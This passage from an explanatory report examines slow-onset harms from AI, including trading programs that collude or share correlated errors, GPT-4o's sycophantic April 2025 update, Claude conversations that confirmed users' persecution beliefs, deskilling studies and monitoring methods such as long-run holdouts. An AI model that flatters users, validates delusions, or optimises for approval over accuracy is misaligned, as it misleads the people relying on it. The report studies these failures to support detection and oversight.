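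The columnist Aaron Brown (2025) argues in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that this is not collusion, because collusion means a secret agreement and these programs have none. His point about the word is reasonable and matters for the law, but the other investors lose the same amount whatever the behavior is called.

### Shared models and correlated errors

Funds that use the same AI model could make the same mistakes at the same time. Like the errors of a single ranking system, these would not cancel out, and even a partial overlap in errors can matter. Suppose *n* funds each misjudge a stock, with errors of typical size σ and a correlation of ρ between any two funds' errors. The typical size of their average error is

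σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging the estimates of 100 funds cuts the typical error to a tenth of a single fund's if their errors are independent, but only to about a third if the errors have a correlation of 0.1. At that correlation, adding more funds hardly reduces the error. A market with hundreds of competing funds can therefore misprice a stock almost as badly as one with far fewer.

In Rogelberg (2025), *‘Artificial stupidity’ made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised*, Michael Clements of the US Government Accountability Office notes that many AI models learn from the same data. If a few companies supplied most models, he says, large numbers of investors might buy or sell at once. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, gave a similar warning in 2024 and called for a "kill switch" for trading programs. A switch might stop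 a program that is making bad trades, but turning off many programs at once could remove buyers from a falling market, much as the withdrawal of high-frequency funds seems to have done in 2007.

To estimate ρ for the market as a whole, regulators would need to know which firms rely on which models, and for what. They already collect some data on hedge funds' borrowing, but a fund's leverage doesn't show whether its forecasts come from the same model as its competitors'. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance, partly because of data gaps and a lack of common definitions.

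### Who else is harmed

Investors in a quantitative fund choose to take a risk, but the fund's forced sales can also hurt people who didn't make that choice. Khandani and Lo believe that the forced sales in 2007 hurt ordinary stock funds that owned the same kinds of companies. They attribute part of the S&P 500's 2.95 percent fall on August 9 to managers cutting risk. A pension fund that had to sell that day would have received less than a few days earlier or later. But whoever bought the shares gained what the pension fund lost, and savers who didn't trade that week were largely unaffected once prices recovered.

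Crowds may do more lasting damage while they are forming. Lou and Polk's results suggest that crowded momentum trading pushes prices beyond what companies are worth, and that the correction takes a year or two. People who buy late overpay, often without knowing that a crowd has formed. Overpriced companies can also raise money too cheaply, at the expense of competitors that might have used it better.

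Lenders are at risk only if a fund loses all its capital. In Khandani and Lo's simulation, the fund with $25 million of capital and $100 million on each side would have lost about $7 million over the three worst days of August 2007, so its lenders would have been safe. They would have been in more danger if the selling had lasted for weeks or if the fund had borrowed more.

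## AI assistants that change users or decline unnoticed

Someone who gets flattering or misleading advice from an AI assistant may never find out, whereas an investor who loses money in a crowded trade will see the loss on a statement. The user may even give the answer a thumbs-up, and that rating can then help train the next version of the assistant.

### How approval enters training

Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of text, then on examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. To estimate what people like, developers often train a preference model to predict which answers people would choose. They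 can also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users in the app.

Approval is a proxy for helpfulness, and it mostly reflects how people feel just after reading an answer. It can therefore reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

Whether a flattering answer scores higher than an honest one depends on how much weight approval gets. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.6 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and accuracy has weight 1 − *w*, the honest answer scores higher overall as long as *w* is below 0.4. Suppose *w* starts at 0.1 and engineers are considering three changes to training, each of which would raise it by 0.15. Any one change would raise *w* to 0.25, and the honest answer would still score higher, but all three together would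 raise it to 0.55, and the flattering answer would score higher.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a failure much like this in GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI often tests small training changes separately, then combines them into one update. The April update included changes meant to better use user feedback, the model's memory of past conversations, and newer data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

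Before the release, the model did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test prompts, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's release checks measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the positive test results and released the update.

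The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

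OpenAI calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment, and it gives no results from removing the changes one at a time. Its account of the decision to release is more credible, because a company has little reason to falsely claim that it overruled its own testers and was wrong. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when A/B test results look good.

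This was closer to an acute failure than to a slow-onset harm, since it came from one update and users noticed within days. But it exposed a different weakness in A/B tests from the one discussed earlier, where the effect is too small to detect. Here the effect was large and the test counted it as an improvement, so testing the update on a hundred times as many people would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

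Suppose OpenAI had instead arrived at the same model through ten updates over a year. Each A/B test would have compared the new version with one that was already almost as flattering, and there might have been no weekend of sudden user complaints. Nobody has shown that this has happened to any assistant. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has been declining from one generation of its Claude models to the next, which is some evidence against a steady worsening, although it comes from the company itself.

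### What 1.5 million conversations contained

The best evidence on ordinary use comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere. They analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments don't reflect her values, or her actions don't fit those values.

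A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are or what she did afterwards, so the researchers measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could lead to one of these outcomes. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one rated the rest from "none" to "severe." The last column of the table applies the severe rates to a service with 100 million conversations a day.

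| Type of potential | What counts as severe | Severe rate | Conversations a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant confirms delusions or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 | about 76,000 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user routinely hands moral judgments to the assistant | 1 in 2,100 | about 48,000 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | about 17,000 |

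Mild cases were much more common, occurring in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each type. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development.

Reality distortion usually came from Claude agreeing with users, and seldom from Claude making things up. In one group of severe cases, users suspected that colleagues, relatives or government agencies were persecuting them. Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. The users then added to the theory and asked again, often over 30 to 50 exchanges. Most groups of reality-distortion conversations escalated this way, but when users asked for moral verdicts or scripts to follow, the conversations mostly stayed at the same level.

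The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018 percent they appeared to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude wrote, and regretted it at once. Sharma and colleagues think the true figures are probably higher, because people who regret following advice may not return to say so.

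Classification errors could push the estimates in the other direction. The severe rate for reality distortion implies about 1,140 conversations in the sample. If the rating model wrongly labeled 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, about 750 of those would be errors. In the researchers' checks, more than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which isn't precise enough to rule out that error rate. So the severe rate is a rough estimate, and the descriptions of these conversations are more informative than the exact number.

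### From conversations to people

The study examined each conversation in isolation, so it can't show how many people had severe reality-distortion conversations or how often, which matters a lot for deciding whether the harm is slow-onset. If everyone has three conversations a day, or 1,095 a year, a rate of 1 in 1,300 gives the average person 0.84 severe conversations a year. If these are spread randomly across users, a little over half of all users will have at least one, and most of those will have only one or two. If 1 percent of users have all of them, they average about 84 a year each, or one every four days.

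The rate is the same in both cases, but only the second looks much like a slow-onset harm, because the same person's beliefs could drift further with each conversation. The second also seems more realistic. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and found that a small number of users had a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones. Emotional conversations aren't necessarily distorting, but in Sharma's data the potential for distortion rose with users' attachment to Claude and their dependence on it.

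Anthropic says its safeguards mostly work on individual exchanges, so they may miss patterns that develop over time. Such a safeguard would not distinguish one user who has 84 worrying conversations, one every four days, from 84 users who have one each.

### Rising rates and higher ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025.

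The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it continued gradually over several months, so the release alone doesn't explain it. Users also talked more about high-risk topics, but the rates rose within those topics too. Users might have become more willing to discuss their problems, or more vulnerable people might have started leaving ratings.

The rise in the share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential could be a side effect of better models. Suppose that out of 1,000 rated conversations, 500 are complaints about failed tasks and 20 have disempowerment potential. If a better model cuts the complaints to 100, the same 20 make up 3.3 percent of the remaining 600 conversations, up from 2 percent. The trend is a good reason to keep measuring, but it is weak evidence that Claude became more harmful.

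For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share fell well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't their own, but it stayed above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. People can regret a message they sent, but someone who believes a conspiracy theory doesn't think anything went wrong.

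A developer that trained directly on these ratings would therefore risk rewarding distortion. To see whether a standard preference model has the same flaw, the researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers from Claude. They generated up to 32 answers to each and picked the one the preference model scored highest. Picking from more answers didn't much change how often the chosen answer was disempowering, so this preference model neither pushed Claude toward distortion nor corrected it.

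High ratings could also mean that people like to delegate and know what they are doing, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, and deferring to an adviser is often sensible. But they also cite an experiment in which people who discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic model became less willing to repair the relationship, and the other person in the conflict had no chance to rate the model's answer.

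### Loneliness and dependence

OpenAI and MIT ran a randomized trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers tracked outcomes such as loneliness, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, 2025). Phang and colleagues report that the effects of voice conversations varied with people's initial emotional state and how long they used the chatbot.

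The trial randomized which version of ChatGPT people used and what they discussed with it, but participants largely chose how much to use it. If heavy users end up lonelier, the chatbot may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. The trial also lasted only four weeks, which is short for a change that might take a year.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them answered again about a year later. People who had used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still be doing so, to use them more for companionship, and to tell them more about themselves. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the number who described a companion-like relationship rose from 173 to 217.

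Heavier use was associated with slightly lower well-being, mainly because heavy users spent less time with other people in person. Someone whose use was one standard deviation above average spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each standard deviation of time with people was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations more well-being. The product is a drop of about 0.02 standard deviations, which would move a person from the 50th percentile of well-being to the 49th.

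No individual user could notice an effect that small, and it may not be an effect at all. The researchers measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so unhappiness might have led people to withdraw from friends and talk to chatbots instead. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants also didn't answer that survey.

Zhang and colleagues cite several more favorable studies, in which AI companions reduced loneliness or helped people feel heard. Sharma and colleagues, however, cite two randomized trials of sustained use that found no lasting benefit to well-being. Together, the studies suggest that companions can comfort people for a while, but they don't establish that a year of use makes the typical person happier or lonelier.

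### Learning less with help

An assistant can also change what people are able to do without it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes a precise measure:

λ = performance without help after a period of assistance − performance without help if there had never been any assistance

A negative λ means that assistance has left people less skilled than they would have been without it. Testing people only before and after they use an assistant can therefore mislead. Suppose a trainee scores 60 before using an assistant and 70 a year later when tested without it, but would have reached 80 by practicing alone. λ is 70 − 80 = −10, even though her score rose by 10 over the year.

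Researchers can estimate λ with a short experiment that randomly assigns who gets AI help. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarizes several such experiments. After brief AI assistance with math or reading, people gave up sooner and did worse on their own. Programmers who had AI help while learning an unfamiliar software library understood it less well afterwards. According to *Brainrot* (2026), that kind of help did not make people significantly more efficient, and the loss was greatest when they used it passively. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) describes an experiment in which high school students with unrestricted AI access did better in practice sessions but worse on the exam, which they took without AI.

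Not every experiment found a loss. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also cites a 2024 study in which AI help improved people's immediate performance and had no detectable effect on their skill afterwards.

How people use an AI assistant seems to affect how well they do without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles and could ask a simulated assistant for help, at a cost. When the cost was lower, they asked more often, and those who asked did worse once the assistant was gone. How much reasoning they had done themselves predicted their later performance better than how often they had asked. This correlation may not be causal, since people who struggle with puzzles are also more likely to ask for help.

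These experiments are good evidence that people learn less from a task when a machine does the thinking. They mostly tested skills that people were still acquiring, and they ended soon after the help stopped, so they don't establish whether experts gradually lose skills they already have.

### Did AI make doctors worse at colonoscopy?

The most discussed evidence on how AI assistants change experts comes from four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced AI software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and doctors used it in some procedures but not others. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025; reviewed in Margaret Zhou, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, 2025) compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and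 the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The 19 doctors were experienced, but none could have detected this drop from their own records. According to the sample-size formula for A/B tests, reliably detecting a six-point fall takes about 840 procedures before the change and 840 after. Each doctor in the study did about 40 unassisted procedures in three months, so collecting 840 would take more than five years.

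*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects critics' objections to the study. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect detection. The study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which also affects detection. Two related measures, the average number of adenomas found per procedure and the number of advanced ones, did not fall significantly.

Some of these objections are weaker than they look. By Zhou's figures, the later group contained more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so that difference should have raised the detection rate. The average number of adenomas per procedure fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. But the number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, stayed the same, which is reassuring. The study also had no comparison group of clinics without AI, so anything else that changed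 that winter could explain the drop.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
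|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors allows a lasting drop of about 5 points, nearly as large as the Polish one. Among the inexperienced doctors, ordinary learning over the roughly 17 months between the first and last phases could have hidden a loss, as in the example of the trainee.

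Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when researchers measured their unassisted work, so the decline might be real but temporary. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), counts somewhat against this. It followed a hospital that installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms, so its doctors also worked both with and without it. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline over three years. The researchers tracked it with CUSUM analysis, which should be good at revealing a small persistent drop, although doctors' growing experience may again have offset some loss.

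Training with AI may even help. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had learned with AI later did better on quality measures than those who had learned without it, though the study covered only six doctors.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence that AI had reduced clinicians' skills and found only the Polish study, so evidence that AI erodes experts' skills is still limited. Losing a skill also isn't always harmful. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. For a doctor, the loss matters if the software breaks down, misses something, or isn't available at the next hospital.

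### When the assistant itself gets worse

An assistant can also decline while its users stay the same. Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of this happening to Claude. The causes were mostly ordinary engineering faults, and none came from training a model on approval. These cases are still a useful test of whether a company's monitoring can detect a partial, uneven decline, because their dates and causes are known.

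The first decline was in August and September 2025. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults:

- A routing error sent some requests to servers set up to handle a different length of text. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
- A wrong setting on some servers corrupted the way Claude chose its next word. An unofficial summary, *a postmortem of three recent issues*, mentions Thai or Chinese characters turning up in English answers.
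- A compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for a chip, had a hidden bug in a step that picks out the most probable next words. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

A routing error affected Claude from August 5 to September 4, according to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). In the log, Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped engineers find the bugs. The company's own evaluations had missed the decline. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic explains that Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes," so a test that checks only the final result can miss them. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Each fault caused different symptoms on different machines, so the complaints didn't seem to have a common cause.

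The second decline affected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes. On March 4, engineers lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude did before answering, because long pauses made the program seem frozen. Their tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits. The company knowingly accepted the worse results but misjudged how much users would mind, and it reversed the change on April 7.

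On March 26, engineers made a change to reduce computing costs. When a user returned after more than an hour away, the program was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once. A bug made it do so on every later turn as well, so Claude kept working while losing track of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause, and they fixed it on April 10.

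On April 16, Anthropic told Claude to keep its messages short, with a limit of 25 words between steps. Weeks of testing had shown no decline. After users complained, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3 percent drop. They removed the instruction on April 20.

A small drop in an AI assistant's performance is easy to miss. If a model solves 70 percent of the tasks in a benchmark, a comparison using 500 separate tasks for each version will reliably detect only drops of about 8 percentage points or more. Detecting a 3-point drop takes about 3,700 tasks per version. Testing both versions on the same tasks reduces the number needed, but a small benchmark can still show no decline when there is one.

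Users had complained for about six weeks before Anthropic fixed all three problems. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), users described very different problems depending on when they used Claude Code and which features they relied on. Some felt the company had misled them, but Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had documented the causes in full. It has promised to test every change to Claude Code's instructions more broadly, release risky changes gradually, and have more of its staff use the same version as the public.

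Complaints are a noisy signal that a model has got worse. Anthropic started looking into them in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from the normal variation in feedback. People may also complain when nothing has changed, and a company has no reason to publish a postmortem about such false alarms. Complaints exposed the problems in these cases because programmers use the assistant all day, remember how well it did last month, and can see when their code fails. Someone who asks an assistant whether her partner is manipulating her has no similar way to check the answer. In Sharma's data, the users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs gave higher ratings than average, so a company relying on complaints would not have found them.

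## Monitoring that detects cumulative effects

Complaints won't reveal a harm that users can't notice, so someone has to look for it deliberately. Most monitoring tools have a different purpose. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 works and found that tools for tracking a model's accuracy or changes in its data are more mature than tools for checking whether its use is responsible. Several other methods suit slow-onset harm better, and the long-run holdout comes closest to measuring a system's total effect directly.

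### Long-run holdouts

A long-run holdout is a random group of users whom a company keeps off a system, or off its updates, for months or years. The holdout shows the updates' combined effect, which, as explained earlier, takes far fewer people to detect than the effect of each update.

When Twitter introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1 percent of accounts worldwide on the old chronological one. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared them with another random 4 percent who had the ranked timeline. Twitter also assigned new accounts at random as people joined, so the chronological group didn't gradually fill with long-standing users. By 2020 it contained nearly 2 million daily users. In Canada, ranking increased the reach of Conservative legislators' tweets by 167 percent and that of Liberal legislators' tweets by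 43 percent.

An experiment at the online radio service Pandora shows how slowly an effect can develop. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Pandora gave almost 35 million listeners different amounts of advertising for 21 months. Nine groups, each with 1 percent of listeners, heard three, four or six ad breaks an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break. Another 10 percent were the control group. Pandora phased in the changes over six weeks in case listeners found a sudden increase jarring.

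A 1 percent increase in ads initially reduced listening by about 0.02 percent, but the effect grew for 12 to 15 months and reached about 0.07 percent. A one-month test would have shown the right direction but only about a third of the final effect. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment with more than 7 million users, in which listening again took more than a year to stabilize but subscriptions took less than six months. The right length for a test therefore depends on the outcome being measured.

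Goli and colleagues also estimated the effects without using the random assignment, as an outsider with ordinary usage data would have to. Those estimates suggested that more ads led to fewer paid subscriptions, but the experiment showed an increase, because some listeners paid to avoid the ads.

Google wanted to know whether people who see many poor ads learn to ignore them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe two ways to measure this in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. In the first, two groups see different versions of the search page for months, and then both see the same version. Any remaining difference between the groups must come from what they saw before. A switch-off test like Meta's can miss this lasting effect.

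The second method gives results sooner. One group sees the new version every day for months. Each day, Google also shows the new version, for that day only, to a fresh random group that normally sees the old one. Suppose the first group clicks on 9 percent of the ads and the one-day group clicks on 10 percent. Both groups see the same version, so months of exposure have made people a tenth less likely to click.

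A study usually took about three months. The results led Google to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. But the daily comparison covers only people who still use the product. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) points out that this comparison ignores changes in how many people come back. If the users who most dislike the ads leave, those who remain may seem satisfied.

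Facebook has shown no newsfeed ads to a random 0.5 percent of its users since 2013. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, used this holdout to test whether ads make Facebook less valuable to people. In 2022 they offered 53,083 users between $5 and $100 to give up Facebook for a month, and each offer had a chance of being real. The median user wanted $31.95 in the group without ads and $31.04 in the group with them. The difference was not significant.

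That is reassuring, but the test could reliably detect only a difference of $3.18 or more, about a tenth of Facebook's value to the median user. If ads cost each of 3 billion users $3 a month, the total would be $108 billion a year, and this study could easily have missed it. The study would have found a clear effect if it had measured time spent on Facebook instead of Facebook's value to users. According to slides on the same experiment by Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, users with ads spent 9.4 percent less time on the site.

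Holdouts remain in use. *KuaFu* (2026) describes a shopping recommender whose developers kept 5 percent of users on the old version for ten months after the full rollout. Sales to everyone else were 1.37 percent higher, so the holdout cost the business only about 0.07 percent of its sales. In *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (2026), engineers turned off two filters for outdated content together for two months, which measured their joint effect. They also found that user reports of outdated content were too rare to give a clear result in any single A/B test.

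A holdout sometimes shows that an early effect later reverses. *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a repost of an article by the company's analysts, describes a year-long test in which Facebook sent some people far fewer notifications. Their use of Facebook fell at first but slowly recovered, and after a year it was higher than the comparison group's.

Most of these studies measured what the company wanted to know, such as clicks, sales or listening time. A holdout can run for a decade without showing that a feed makes people sleep less if nobody asks about their sleep. Holdouts also require engineers to maintain an old version, and the people in them miss real improvements. A company can limit what they miss by giving them security fixes and holding back only the changes it wants to study.

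### When everyone else changes the holdout's world

A system can still affect people in a holdout group through the people who use it. In Twitter's experiment, users with the chronological timeline saw tweets that others had found through the ranked timeline and shared. Researchers call this contamination. Huszár and colleagues expect it to shrink the difference between the groups, so their results probably understate the effect of ranking.

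Suppose a ranking system makes each user 1 point more hostile by changing which posts she sees first, and another 3 points by changing what everyone writes. People in the holdout escape only the first effect. Comparing them with other users therefore shows a harm of 1 point when the true total is 4, and adding more people to the holdout doesn't correct the error.

Twitter's holdout was also incomplete because its members still received personalized search results and suggestions about whom to follow. The company also used differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the experiment changed the system it was measuring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their study of ads. A small holdout can't show how the products on sale, their prices and the content on Facebook might change if nobody on Facebook saw ads.

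One remedy is to hold out whole communities, such as towns whose residents mostly interact with each other. This captures more of the total effect but is much less precise, because people in the same town tend to change together. If 1 percent of the variation in an outcome is between towns, a million people in 100 equal towns give about as much information as 10,000 people chosen individually. The same remedy would suit pricing software, since a gas station without it still competes with stations that have it.

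### Surrogates that predict the long term

Companies try to predict long-term results instead of waiting a year for each one. They use past data to learn how short-term measures, called surrogates, relate to a later outcome. In a new test, they measure the surrogates after a few weeks and use them to predict that outcome. Economists call a prediction that combines several surrogates a surrogate index. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) uses the relevance of ads and the quality of their landing pages to predict whether people will learn to ignore ads.

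*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the usual assumptions. Let *A* be the treatment, *S* the surrogates, *X* what was known about the user beforehand, and *Y* the long-term outcome. The company must assign *A* at random, or effectively at random given *X*. Surrogacy requires that *A* does not help predict *Y* once *S* and *X* are known. Comparability requires that *S* and *X* predict *Y* in the new test just as they did in the old data.

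Surrogacy fails when a change affects people by a route that bypasses the surrogate. Suppose, in past data, an extra 10 minutes of viewing a day goes with a 2-point rise in satisfaction a year later. A new autoplay feature adds 10 minutes, so the index predicts a gain of 2 points. But autoplay also disturbs people's sleep, which lowers their satisfaction by 5 points without affecting their viewing time, so the true effect is a loss of 3 points.

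*When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) describes such bypasses as common in practice. Companies often can't check for them because they have no data that records both the treatment and the long-term outcome for the same people. Hidden differences between users are another problem. People who love music may listen more and also keep their subscriptions longer, which makes extra listening look more valuable than it is. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that a change can then raise short-term engagement while reducing the number of users who stay, known as the surrogate paradox.

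*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes comparability as the assumption that the link between short-term and long-term outcomes is the same in short and long experiments. This assumption can fail simply because time has passed. Optimization can also weaken the link. Once engineers choose features by their effect on the index, the index becomes another proxy, and they will tend to pick features that raise it without improving the long-term outcome.

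To check a surrogate index, a company has to compare the index's predictions with long-term results, which requires at least some long-run experiments or holdouts. Surrogates can therefore make a few holdouts more useful, but they are a poor replacement for holdouts.

### Panels that follow the same people

A panel study surveys or tests the same people repeatedly. It can measure outcomes that never appear in a company's records, such as sleep, friendships, debts or exam results. It can also follow people who quit the product.

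Surveying the same people repeatedly makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose sleep varies between people with a standard deviation of 60 minutes, and people's answers a year apart have a correlation of 0.8. The changes within individuals then have a standard deviation of about 38 minutes. Detecting an average loss of 5 minutes takes about 450 people surveyed twice, compared with about 2,300 in each survey if researchers ask different people each time.

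Finding the cause is harder. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata et al., 2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children for three years. When a child used social media more than usual for that child, depressive symptoms tended to be higher the next year, but higher symptoms did not predict more social media use later. Because the study compared children with themselves, fixed differences such as family background can't explain the result. A new problem, such as bullying, still could, since it might increase both social media use and depressive symptoms.

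Dropouts can hide harm. If a product seriously harms 200 of 1,000 people in a panel, and half of them drop out along with a fifth of the others, the share of harmed people in the panel falls from 20 percent to 13.5 percent. This is a realistic concern because nearly two-thirds of participants in the Character.AI study described earlier were missing from the follow-up survey.

Combining a panel with a holdout would solve much of the problem of establishing cause. Researchers would survey people in the holdout and a comparison group every year about outcomes that matter to them. Facebook's study of ads came close, but it surveyed people only once. Response rates were also low and uneven, at 3.1 percent of those who saw the invitation in the group without ads and 2.4 percent in the group with ads. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for this, which works only if they had data on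 the factors that affected whether people responded.

### Trends in usage logs

Companies already log how people use their products, so looking for trends in those logs costs little compared with running a panel. The Claude study described earlier used AI to sort conversations by their potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions. The same approach could track the share of conversations in which users ask for moral verdicts, or the share of a feed made up of angry posts.

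Anthropic (2026) tested a way to let outsiders do such research. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. A researcher wrote a question, Claude answered it for every conversation, and software grouped the answers into categories. Researchers saw only the categories and their sizes. The Stanford group found that in more than half of conversations, people delegated work that affects others or is hard to undo.

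Anthropic could review the findings for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and details that would help people misuse its models, but it could not otherwise control what the researchers published. It altered or removed less than 5 percent of the categories in each study, mainly to avoid revealing how people got around its safeguards. Outsiders have much more independence under this arrangement than when they rely on the company's own reports, though Anthropic still chose the partners and ran the software.

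Protecting privacy made errors harder to find. The results depended on how researchers worded their questions, and nobody could read the conversations to check the answers. The groups therefore practiced on public chats, but these were more casual than typical Claude use, and some questions that worked well on them produced misleading categories on the real data. The reviews also made the program slow and expensive.

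These studies were snapshots. To detect a trend, researchers must repeat the measurement and keep the measuring tool constant. Suppose 1 percent of conversations are harmful every year, and an AI classifier catches 80 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. The measured rate would be 1.79 percent. If an updated classifier still catches 80 percent but wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest, the measured rate rises to 2.78 percent, although the actual rate has not changed.

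A company that deletes conversations to protect privacy can't use the obvious solution, which is to run the new classifier on the old conversations as well. A small archive from users who agree to long-term storage would help, though these users may not be typical. To find out whether the same people keep having worrying conversations, the company would also have to link each person's conversations before removing the names.

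### Incident reports and the missing denominator

Public databases collect news reports of harm from AI, but the number of reports is a poor measure of risk. It depends on three things:

reports = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

Reports of harm can double because a product has become more dangerous, because more people use it, or because journalists cover it more. To estimate the harm per use, researchers need a measure of use, such as miles driven or conversations held, and a rough estimate of how much harm goes unreported.

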